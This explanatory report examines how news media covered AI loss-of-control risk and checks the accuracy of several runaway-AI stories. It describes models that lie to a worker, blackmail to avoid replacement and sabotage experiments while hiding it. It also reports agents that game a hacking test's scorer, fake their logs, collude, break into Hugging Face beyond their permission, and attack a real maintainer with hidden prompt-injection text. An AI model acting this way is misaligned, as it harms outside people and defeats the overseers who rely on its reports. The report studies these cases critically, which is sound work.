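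The printed instructions to GPT-4o mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness and transparency, wording that seems to come from another category. The model apparently sorted by the category's name instead. Allaham and colleagues checked its work against 1,060 summaries they had sorted by hand. It had found 95% of the summaries they considered existential, but they had put a quarter of the ones it labelled existential in other categories. The 7.2% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and existential risk would stay at the bottom of the table either way.

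Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used different categories in a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into seven types of risk drawn up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The share of articles that included one type, the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, ranged from 14% in Australia to 21% in Israel.

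These figures are much larger than 7.2%, but they count a broader type of risk that includes both AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes and AI that is simply unreliable, such as a chatbot that cannot do arithmetic. The slow loss of people's say in decisions, which Chin and colleagues regard as a loss of control, belongs to a separate type about how people use AI, which appeared in between 6% and 11% of articles. Loss of control can therefore seem a large or a small part of the news, depending on which category is used.

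### Countries and political leanings

Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk received the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% of the articles describing a harm. The figure was 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. However, the sample did not cover these regions broadly. About 87% of the European articles came from Britain and Ireland, the Middle Eastern articles came only from Israel and Turkey, and the researchers collected none from Latin America.

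Coverage differed more clearly between countries on more immediate harms. In the six-country study by Allaham and colleagues, social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of South African articles and 25% of Israeli ones. Misuse was the leading concern in Britain (38%) and Australia (39%), but in the United States (31%) it fell behind social and economic harms. The researchers suggest that local history matters, citing South Africa's concern with social justice, but they did not test this.

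Across all the countries in the global study, 9.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8% in left-leaning ones, based on ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The share was much higher in right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, at 23.1%, but the sample has very few such articles, and three out of thirteen would give that percentage.

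American outlets also seem to have meant different things by unsafe AI. Allaham and colleagues report that right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might wipe out humanity or take control of civilisation, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about weak and unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. The researchers illustrate this contrast with quotations but do not measure how common it was. Nearly all the right-leaning articles, about 430 out of 460, came from five websites: Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and The Patriot Post. The contrast may therefore not apply to larger conservative news organisations.

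Misuse appeared in 43% of the articles on right-leaning American sites and 36% of those on left-leaning ones, but the category sometimes covered opposite complaints. Right-leaning sites often warned that the government or technology companies might make AI "woke" and suppress conservative opinion, while left-leaning sites warned that somebody might use AI to spread far-right conspiracy theories. Both warnings were about the wrong people controlling AI, rather than about nobody controlling it.

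In 2018, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found a different divide in Britain, where right-leaning outlets stressed economics, automation and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy. Allaham and colleagues cite this finding and add that Roe and Perkins saw no strong polarisation in British headlines from 2023. On this evidence, fear of losing control was somewhat more common on the right by 2024, but it was less partisan than some other political issues.

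### The arguments behind the coverage

The counts so far record only whether each danger is mentioned. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) examines the arguments people were having. It draws on 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023, and 57 interviews with people who work in AI, conducted in 2021 and 2023.

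To analyse the texts, the researchers used a program that places words close together if writers use them in similar contexts and groups neighbouring words into topics. On Twitter, the "existential risk" topic included words such as "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". The closest match among the newspaper topics they published combined "doomsday" with autonomous weapons and campaigns to stop them, and another topic included "dystopian" and "science fiction". Newspapers gave relatively more space to products such as smart speakers, while Twitter users gave more to social issues. Because the researchers chose which topics to publish and named them, the topics are clues to the vocabulary of the debate but cannot show how common any fear was.

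Anthis and colleagues concluded that people disagree about AI mainly over whether engineers design its abilities or the abilities emerge from data, whether it is a tool or something more like a coworker, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. The second disagreement is the most relevant to loss of control. If AI is a tool, a story about AI "going rogue" blames the wrong party. One professor they interviewed, who had sat on an international AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard, insisted that AI cannot be evil when it follows orders and that the blame belongs to whoever gave them.

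One researcher said in an interview that he thought an obedient tool was the greater danger. He pointed out how much damage he could do with one if he were "evil and creative", and wanted AI that was clever enough to refuse. Such an AI would be safer in a criminal's hands, but it would also sometimes defy its user, which is what many people mean by losing control.

Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a warning can backfire as it spreads. If someone warns that superintelligence is coming and governments must therefore regulate it strictly, other people may repeat only the first part, which investors can see as an opportunity. Their example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called critical in the decision to start the company. The mechanism is plausible, but they support it with one anecdote and did not measure how often it happens.

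### Alarm and accuracy

A count of alarming words measures tone, and an alarming tone can be justified. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, an accurate report will probably use words like "warning" and "risk" as often as an exaggerated one. An article that dismisses warnings about AI may also add to the count, since it has to mention them. Warnings rose after ChatGPT's launch, perhaps because reporters became more excitable, because they had more to report, or both. Chatbots did, for example, make it easier to write convincing fraudulent emails. Judging whether a story was accurate requires comparing it with what happened.

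The studies also sampled different outlets, so differences between the earlier and later figures may reflect the change of outlet as much as the passage of time. Fast and Horvitz studied a single prestigious American newspaper, whereas Ryazanov and colleagues deliberately excluded sites that charge for access. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted for the global study, often because of paywalls. All five studies used only English-language texts, which seriously limits what they can show about worldwide opinion. None of them counted pictures, so their percentages don't capture images such as the Terminator's skeleton that may accompany an article.

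The newest articles in these studies are from October 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Loss of control has very likely taken up a larger share of AI news since then, but these samples are too old to measure the increase.

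## Were earlier reports of AI out of control accurate?

Of seven famous stories about runaway AI from 2017 to early 2026, only one describes an event that never took place. The other six began with something real, and important details changed or disappeared as people retold them. An accuracy check of six questions catches most of these changes:

1. Did the event happen?
2. Was it a test, a simulation or the real world?
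3. What had people told the system to do?
4. How much did people steer it along the way?
5. Did anyone observe the motive in the story, or did somebody infer it?
6. Did anyone correct the story, and did the correction travel as far as the original?

Instructing an agent is different from steering it towards a particular action. The manager of the food wholesaler told the agent to cut costs, but nobody steered it towards the cold-store alarm.

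Motive is the hardest of these to check. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can differ from whatever produced the answer. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists such "unfaithful reasoning" among the behaviours that experimenters have observed. Reporters tend to quote the written reasoning as an admission of motive, though a log of what the system did is much better evidence.

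### Facebook's negotiating bots (2017)

In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two bots after they invented a secret language. Some reports said the engineers had done so in a panic.

The bots came from a research paper, *Deal or No Deal?*, by Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech. The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people over books, hats and balls, which were worth different numbers of points to each side. The programs first learned from dialogues between humans, then practised against each other to win more points. The points depended only on the deal, so nothing rewarded good English. When both programs kept learning, their messages drifted into strings like "balls have zero to me to me to me". To prevent this, the researchers let only one program learn while the other kept its human-like wording, and they continued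 the project.

The AI's language did drift, but there was no panic, and calling the language "secret" implied intent when the drift was a side effect of the scoring. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, complained at the time that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The story kept circulating despite the correction, and USA Today was still debunking it in 2021.

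The paper also reported a more newsworthy result. Without being programmed to do so, some bots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could give it up later as a concession.

### LaMDA and the engineer who thought it could feel (2022)

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, meaning able to feel. The headline correctly presented this as Lemoine's opinion. Many retellings focused more on LaMDA's statement that being switched off "would be exactly like death for me".

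The transcript Lemoine published shows how much the conversation depended on him. He and a colleague had combined several sessions and edited their own questions, though not the answers. In one question, they told LaMDA they assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA answered yes. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said this was because Tiku had treated it like a robot, so it had behaved like one. His explanation weakens his own case, because if LaMDA's answers followed the questioner's expectations, its claim to be sentient wasn't evidence that it was.

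LaMDA also only produced text, so the case did not involve a loss of control, although people often describe it that way. Google put Lemoine on leave and later dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Its spokesman said there was "lots of evidence against" sentience, which was itself too strong a claim because there is no accepted test for whether a machine can feel. The transcript doesn't settle the question either way.

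### GPT-4 and the hired worker (2023)

In the popular version of this story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a human and pretended to be blind to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

The source is the system card for GPT-4, a safety document that OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, was testing whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without help. During the test, the model exchanged messages with a real worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model, which the testers had asked to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

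The model did therefore lie, and its motive is about as well documented as a model's motive can be. But most versions of the story left out how much help it had. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out, from the testers' longer account, that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. Most versions also omitted the result of the test, which was that GPT-4 was no good at copying itself. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make the general point that an experiment may show that a model can do something when people set it up to, without showing that it tends to do it.

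### The drone that "killed" its operator (2023)

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes forbade it to fire. Hamilton said that it "killed the operator" because the operator was keeping it from its objective, and that when its trainers took away points for this, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it. The Royal Aeronautical Society, the conference's organiser, included his account in its online summary under a heading about Skynet, and news outlets around the world reported the story.

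No such simulation existed. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. The society added his correction to its summary, and many outlets updated their articles. The reporters had quoted a senior officer accurately, so their main mistake was publishing before asking the Air Force.

The idea behind the story is sound, and almost the same as Norbert Wiener's 1960 example of a war machine that sacrifices its own country to win on points. Sceptics who took the correction as proof that the danger was imaginary went too far, but so did Hamilton, who said the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible. A thought experiment can't show whether a real drone would behave as the story describes, because that depends on how engineers train it.

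### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test (2025)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card that described the model trying to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the card's figure of "84 percent of rollouts" (runs of a test) in its headline. The article explained the set-up, but anyone who read only the headline could easily have concluded that Claude blackmails most people who try to switch it off.

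Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* gave a full account the following month. Everyone in the scenario is fictional. The model plays "Alex", an agent that handles a company's email and can send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions are to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is about to replace it with a system with a more global outlook, and that Kyle is having an affair.

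The researchers then ruled out the honest alternatives. The emails imply that colleagues have already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody can reach the chief executive in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agree with him. This left what the researchers called a "binary dilemma", which made the misbehaviour easier to count. They ran the test 100 times on each of 16 models.

| Model | Runs that ended in blackmail |
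|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

The researchers also saw no misbehaviour when they removed both reasons for blackmail, so that nobody threatened to replace the model and its goals did not conflict with the company's. Either reason alone could produce misbehaviour.

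The blackmail story was accurate in substance. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and models often misbehaved in these tests even when directly ordered not to. But the rates are a poor guide to how often an agent in a real office would blackmail someone, because the researchers had worked hard to remove the alternatives that a real office usually offers.

Some news outlets got details wrong as the story spread. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Claude Opus 4 had misbehaved in as many as 96% of tested scenarios, but the figure refers to 96% of the runs of one scenario. The Decoder, a news site about AI, said that the model used blackmail more often when it "believed" the situation was real. Anthropic had written, more carefully, that the model misbehaved more when it "stated" that the situation was real.

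### What happened to the blackmail afterwards

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The company now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the text that models first learn from. The safety training that followed consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and didn't remove the behaviour when models acted as agents.

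Training on examples of a model refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios helped surprisingly little, reducing misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, misbehaviour fell to 3%. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about the character it wanted Claude to have and on stories about AI behaving admirably. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, so fiction about AI may have some influence on how models behave.

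A perfect score on a well-known test is only limited evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere, because developers can train for the test. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved on such a test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures and found several, again in simulations. In one simulation, a project lead at an AI company has overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run it replaced an essential file with one full of zeros, so that the experiment appeared to work but did nothing. It admitted this only when asked directly. Ten of the other eleven models never hid any interference,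 although most sometimes interfered openly.

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues could not tell whether this affected its behavior. They warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had adjusted the scenario until particular models misbehaved.

### Does a language model "blackmail" anyone?

The philosopher Mariana Lins Costa thinks the problem starts before any journalist is involved, in the language used to describe what an AI did. *The Ghost in the Grammar* (Costa, 2026) draws on Nietzsche's argument that grammar leads people to imagine a doer behind every deed. English requires a subject for the verb "blackmail", so "Claude blackmailed Kyle" suggests that somebody inside the machine chose to do it.

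Costa instead describes a language model as repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next, given everything before it. In one version of the test, the emails mention an executive whom his colleagues distrust, a secret affair, and a capable "Alex" that has just turned the company's losses into a profit. Blackmail is the obvious next scene in such a story. Giving the model a name and a role also makes it more likely to write as a person would, and people in books usually want to survive. The researchers had revised the story until the model's continuation was blackmail, and on this view the 96% measures how strongly that particular story leads to that ending.

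She applies the same method to "Claudius", an agent that Anthropic set up to run a small shop. Claudius claimed to have signed a contract at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic called this an identity crisis. Costa points out that the agent had been told it was running a real business. In fact, staff of the testing company played its suppliers, and its "emails" were messages on Slack, an office chat service. She suggests that muddled text was a reasonable response to this setup, but this is speculative, and Anthropic says it does not know the cause.

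Costa also finds the researchers inconsistent. In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI refer to models "intentionally underperforming" in the summary, but say in the main text that their definition does not depend on intent. She worries that such language lets companies and armies shift responsibility onto machines, as if an atomic bomb had "detonated of its own accord".

Costa's criticism of the vocabulary is fair, and she has a good argument against a survival instinct, since models also blackmailed Kyle when nobody was threatening to replace them. Her own explanation is weaker. If the story alone produced the blackmail, models that are similarly good at continuing a story should do it about equally often, but GPT-4.1 did it in 80% of runs and GPT-4o in 15%. Costa could reply that safety training changes which endings are likely, which is probably true, but then the models themselves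 differ in what they tend to do, and safety researchers were trying to measure that difference. She also writes that most of the models exceeded 80%, when only five of the 16 did.

### Moltbook (2026)

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, while people watched. Within days there were reports that the agents had founded a religion, wanted a language that humans could not read, and were calling for the end of humanity. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer and act on a schedule.

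The posts existed on a live website, but it was often unclear who had written them. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a great deal of "clearly human activity pretending to be powerful or interesting AI behavior". The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the programmer Scott Shambaugh, whom an agent attacked that February, cites an early Tsinghua University estimate that 54% of the activity came from humans posing as bots. He adds that it is unclear whether these people typed the posts themselves or told their agents what to write.

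Moltbook was therefore poor evidence that machines left to themselves turn against people. Even a post that no human had requested came from a model trained on human writing, which includes plenty of science fiction about robot revolts. But the site was not entirely a hoax, since by the same estimate nearly half the activity came from the agents themselves. The more practical danger was that an outsider could have taken over other people's agents, because the site's database was unsecured.

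### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh (2026)

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered an improvement to the code. He rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved and had reserved that task for beginners. The agent then published an angry post of about 1,100 words that named him and accused him of gatekeeping. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* said the bot had "retaliated".

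This happened to a real person, and the dispute is about how much a human was involved. Shambaugh used the agent's public activity to show that it had worked for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. No person works like that, so software was almost certainly doing the work. But someone could still have sent the software a message shortly before it published the attack.

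The operator then came forward anonymously and called the episode a social experiment. By this account, the operator sent the agent only brief messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", did not ask for the attack, and did not see it before publication. When complaints came in, the operator told the agent to "act more professional", but left it running for six days after the attack.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", along with an instruction not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

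Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or produced it in an ordinary chat session. These are reasonable guesses, but they rest partly on an anonymous person's word and a file that nobody can verify. He is less cautious in the introduction to each of his follow-up posts, where he states without qualification that the agent acted "autonomously".

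Other people have been surer than the evidence allows, in both directions. Lynch and colleagues write that the agent published the attack "to coerce him into reversing the decision", which is a plausible reading of the post, but no one observed that motive. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* says that a coder "had his AI agent create an entire smear campaign", which presents a one-in-five possibility as fact. 404 Media was more accurate when it said, at the time of the attack, that there was no way of knowing.

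### The invented quotes and the wrong victim

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that attributed several quotations to Shambaugh's blog. He noticed that he had never written them. He guessed that the writers had used a chatbot, and that it had made up plausible quotations because it could not open his blog, which blocks AI tools.

Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* recounts a slightly different explanation from the reporter responsible, Benj Edwards. Edwards was working in bed with a fever and asked an AI tool to pick out exact quotations. When it refused, Edwards pasted the blog post into ChatGPT to find out why, then mistook ChatGPT's paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. Ars Technica withdrew the article and its editor apologised. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter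 Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that Edwards later lost the job.

The false quotations had no bearing on whether the attack took place. But Shambaugh complained that the first brief notice, which said only that the story had not met the site's standards, had led some people to doubt that the attack had happened. He asked for the full text to go back up with a clear reason for the retraction.

That spring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues published a study of more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. They counted 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. This category includes an agent openly ignoring an instruction, so the count is not limited to secret plotting. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. OpenClaw spread during the same months, so part of the rise may have come from people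 using more agents.

The Guardian covered this research and included the Rathbun case. *Controller Error*, a blog post written with AI assistance, quotes the Guardian's claim that the agent "tried to shame its human controller". Shambaugh was a stranger whose project the agent had approached, not its controller. According to *Controller Error*, the researchers had distinguished the victim from the operator, and the Guardian had not corrected the mistake when the blog post appeared. By then, at least one other outlet, Inshorts, had repeated the error in its headline, *AI agent shames user for blocking its action*.

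This small mistake made the story resemble *R.U.R.*, a play in which the servants turn on their masters. It also drew attention away from what an operator owes to strangers harmed by an unsupervised agent. The operator could have switched this agent off at any time, so the case shows poor supervision more than a loss of control.

### Four types of error

Most of the mistakes in these stories are of four types, and one story can contain several.

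| Error | Where it appeared | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | The drone; the panic at Facebook | Asking the organisation whether it happened |
| Test told as a real event | Claude's blackmail, in headlines | Reading how the researchers built the test |
| Human steering left out | LaMDA, GPT-4, Moltbook | Asking who wrote the prompts and who worked the website |
| Motive added | The bots' "secret" language, LaMDA's fear of death, Claude's wish to survive, Rathbun's revenge | Separating what the system did from explanations of why |

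An invented event is the most embarrassing error but also the easiest to correct, because someone can deny it, as the Air Force did within days. When a report adds a motive, that error tends to last, because nobody can look inside a model and confirm that it did not want revenge. Even researchers who know this still write as though they had seen the motive.

Debunkers are prone to the same errors. Techdirt assumed an intention that nobody had observed, but attributed it to the operator instead of the machine. Researchers did contrive the blackmail scenario, but people who dismiss the result for that reason still have to explain why some models resorted to blackmail and others did not.

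The objection that such behaviour happens only in tests has also become weaker. In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had seen no evidence of it in real use. Thirteen months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, as its *Incident Report* (2026) describes.

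## Did AI agents "go rogue" in the summer of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real companies and people during tests, though nobody had told them to. These agents went rogue in the sense that they did something their operators did not want. But the phrase leaves out that the operators had switched off safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, had seen warning signs for weeks.

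The most serious case was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

### A hacking test with impossible questions

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most its models could do. In early July it started tens of thousands of agents, each in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal store.

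Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. About 95% of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and they rarely gave up.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that agents could see the names of one another's folders in the software store, so it created a folder and wrote a request for help as the name. Other agents found the folder and replied in the same way. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Two of the three investigators work for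 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them examine its records.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task and could have submitted these flags for full marks. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which mentions a further check on whether an agent got its flag by using the intended flaw. The agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

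They organised this work among themselves. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts to others. They adopted commands such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another's actions. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and urged them to risk their own test runs in experiments that might help the rest. One agent promised to do this but then tried to put it off for two hours, and another pressed it to keep its promise.

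Some agents sought records from Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other work to join in. About 700 eventually took part. They ran their own programs on 41 servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained some private data. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

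### How the two companies worked out what had happened

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident, without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company took the incident for misuse, supposing that an attacker had either removed the safeguards from a commercial model or used a model that anyone can download. A victim of such an attack cannot easily tell whether a person ordered it.

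OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm went off inside OpenAI, where agents had taken administrator control of a group of research computers. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own records. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

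These matching records show that the event happened, and they make a publicity stunt very unlikely. The law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspected one that summer, but Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it.

The agents began in a test but ended up inside another company's working systems, and the evidence suggests they knew it. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. One wrote that its user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it."

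### What were the agents after?

OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken in to steal the answers. In its July announcement, the company wrote that they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken solutions from Hugging Face's database. The Decoder repeated this explanation a week later.

Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion in August. They examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% aimed mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% aimed mainly to get solutions or records of earlier attempts. These categories can overlap, since a record of another attempt might also reveal something about the scorer. An AI model sorted the cases, and the investigators had little time to check the results.

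Better evidence is that the agents had been able to calculate correct flags since the first night, so most of them had little need to steal any. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag, but it still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. METR's version fits the facts better. In both versions the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither describes them as wanting freedom, survival or revenge.

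The agents also tried to falsify their own records. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had made one command look like another or faked its output. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial of the technique. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, and there were only rare and weak signs that they wanted to fool people. In one of the clearest examples, an agent wrote an innocent-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

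That is less sinister than a plot against OpenAI's staff, but only partly reassuring. An agent that can fake its logs for a scorer can also fake them for the human investigators who rely on them to work out what happened.

A few agents refused to take part. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Others objected to particular tactics. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), though the group was already breaking into servers. Doubts seldom lasted. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because the attack was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Very few agents considered alerting a human, and none of those did.

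### How far can the investigation be trusted?

The METR and Redwood investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the later takeover of OpenAI's own computers. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and they could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

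They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some judgement calls while drafting.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. Its summary of the malicious code change, for instance, did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

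These limits matter more for claims about motive than for claims about what happened. Hugging Face's own records confirm the intrusion, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly it had contained its agents. The claims about why agents joined, or how rarely they tried to deceive people, rest on one AI model's reading of what other AI models wrote.

### What OpenAI had already seen

Agents had started a message board before the July one. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the software store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

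On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents taking the ExploitGym test. Staff traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses it knew about, wiping the board in the process. It let its hacking tests resume on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the board or understand its significance.

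OpenAI also has AI monitors that read its agents' reasoning and flag trouble, but it had not switched them on for this test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

Training had encouraged this behaviour too. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI also found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of the main model's training runs.

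The break-in was probably a "deviation", the mildest degree on Apollo Research's scale for loss of control, because the known damage was limited and the companies contained it. OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time, but for eleven days it did not, because nobody with the authority to stop it understood what was happening. It began stopping the test on 19 July. Norbert Wiener had worried about this kind of delay in 1960. OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot", meaning evidence that worse incidents are possible.

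### The Mythos 5 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the agents in its test open internet access and disabled some safety filters to measure how dangerous they might be in a cyberattack. The agents therefore did not have to break out of anything. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, with no known harm.

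An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them. It tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its volunteer maintainer. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent also hid instructions in its submission meant to hijack any AI tool reviewing the code. In a separate run, an agent published its own account details so that other agents taking the test could use them.

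Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the set-up. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI listed five possible contributing factors, one being that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. This suggests a simple defence, that the agents just did what they were told, since people had asked them to hack, given them internet access and set no limits.

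The agent's reasoning partly supported this defence. It wrote that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but it still seems to have thought the developers there were part of the exercise, which would mean it attacked a real person by mistake.

AISI tested that explanation by replaying the scenario, and published the results in October 2026 as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The rate of attacks did not fall in replays where AISI told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when AISI asked the model about the attack separately, it often described attacking as harmful.

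The replays are strong evidence that the model did not simply misunderstand. It could recognise the harm when someone asked about it, but it still attacked when it was trying to complete a task. However, it may not have believed what AISI told it about the target. The separate answers also do not prove that the agent weighed the harm before it attacked, because answering a question about ethics is a different task from finishing a job.

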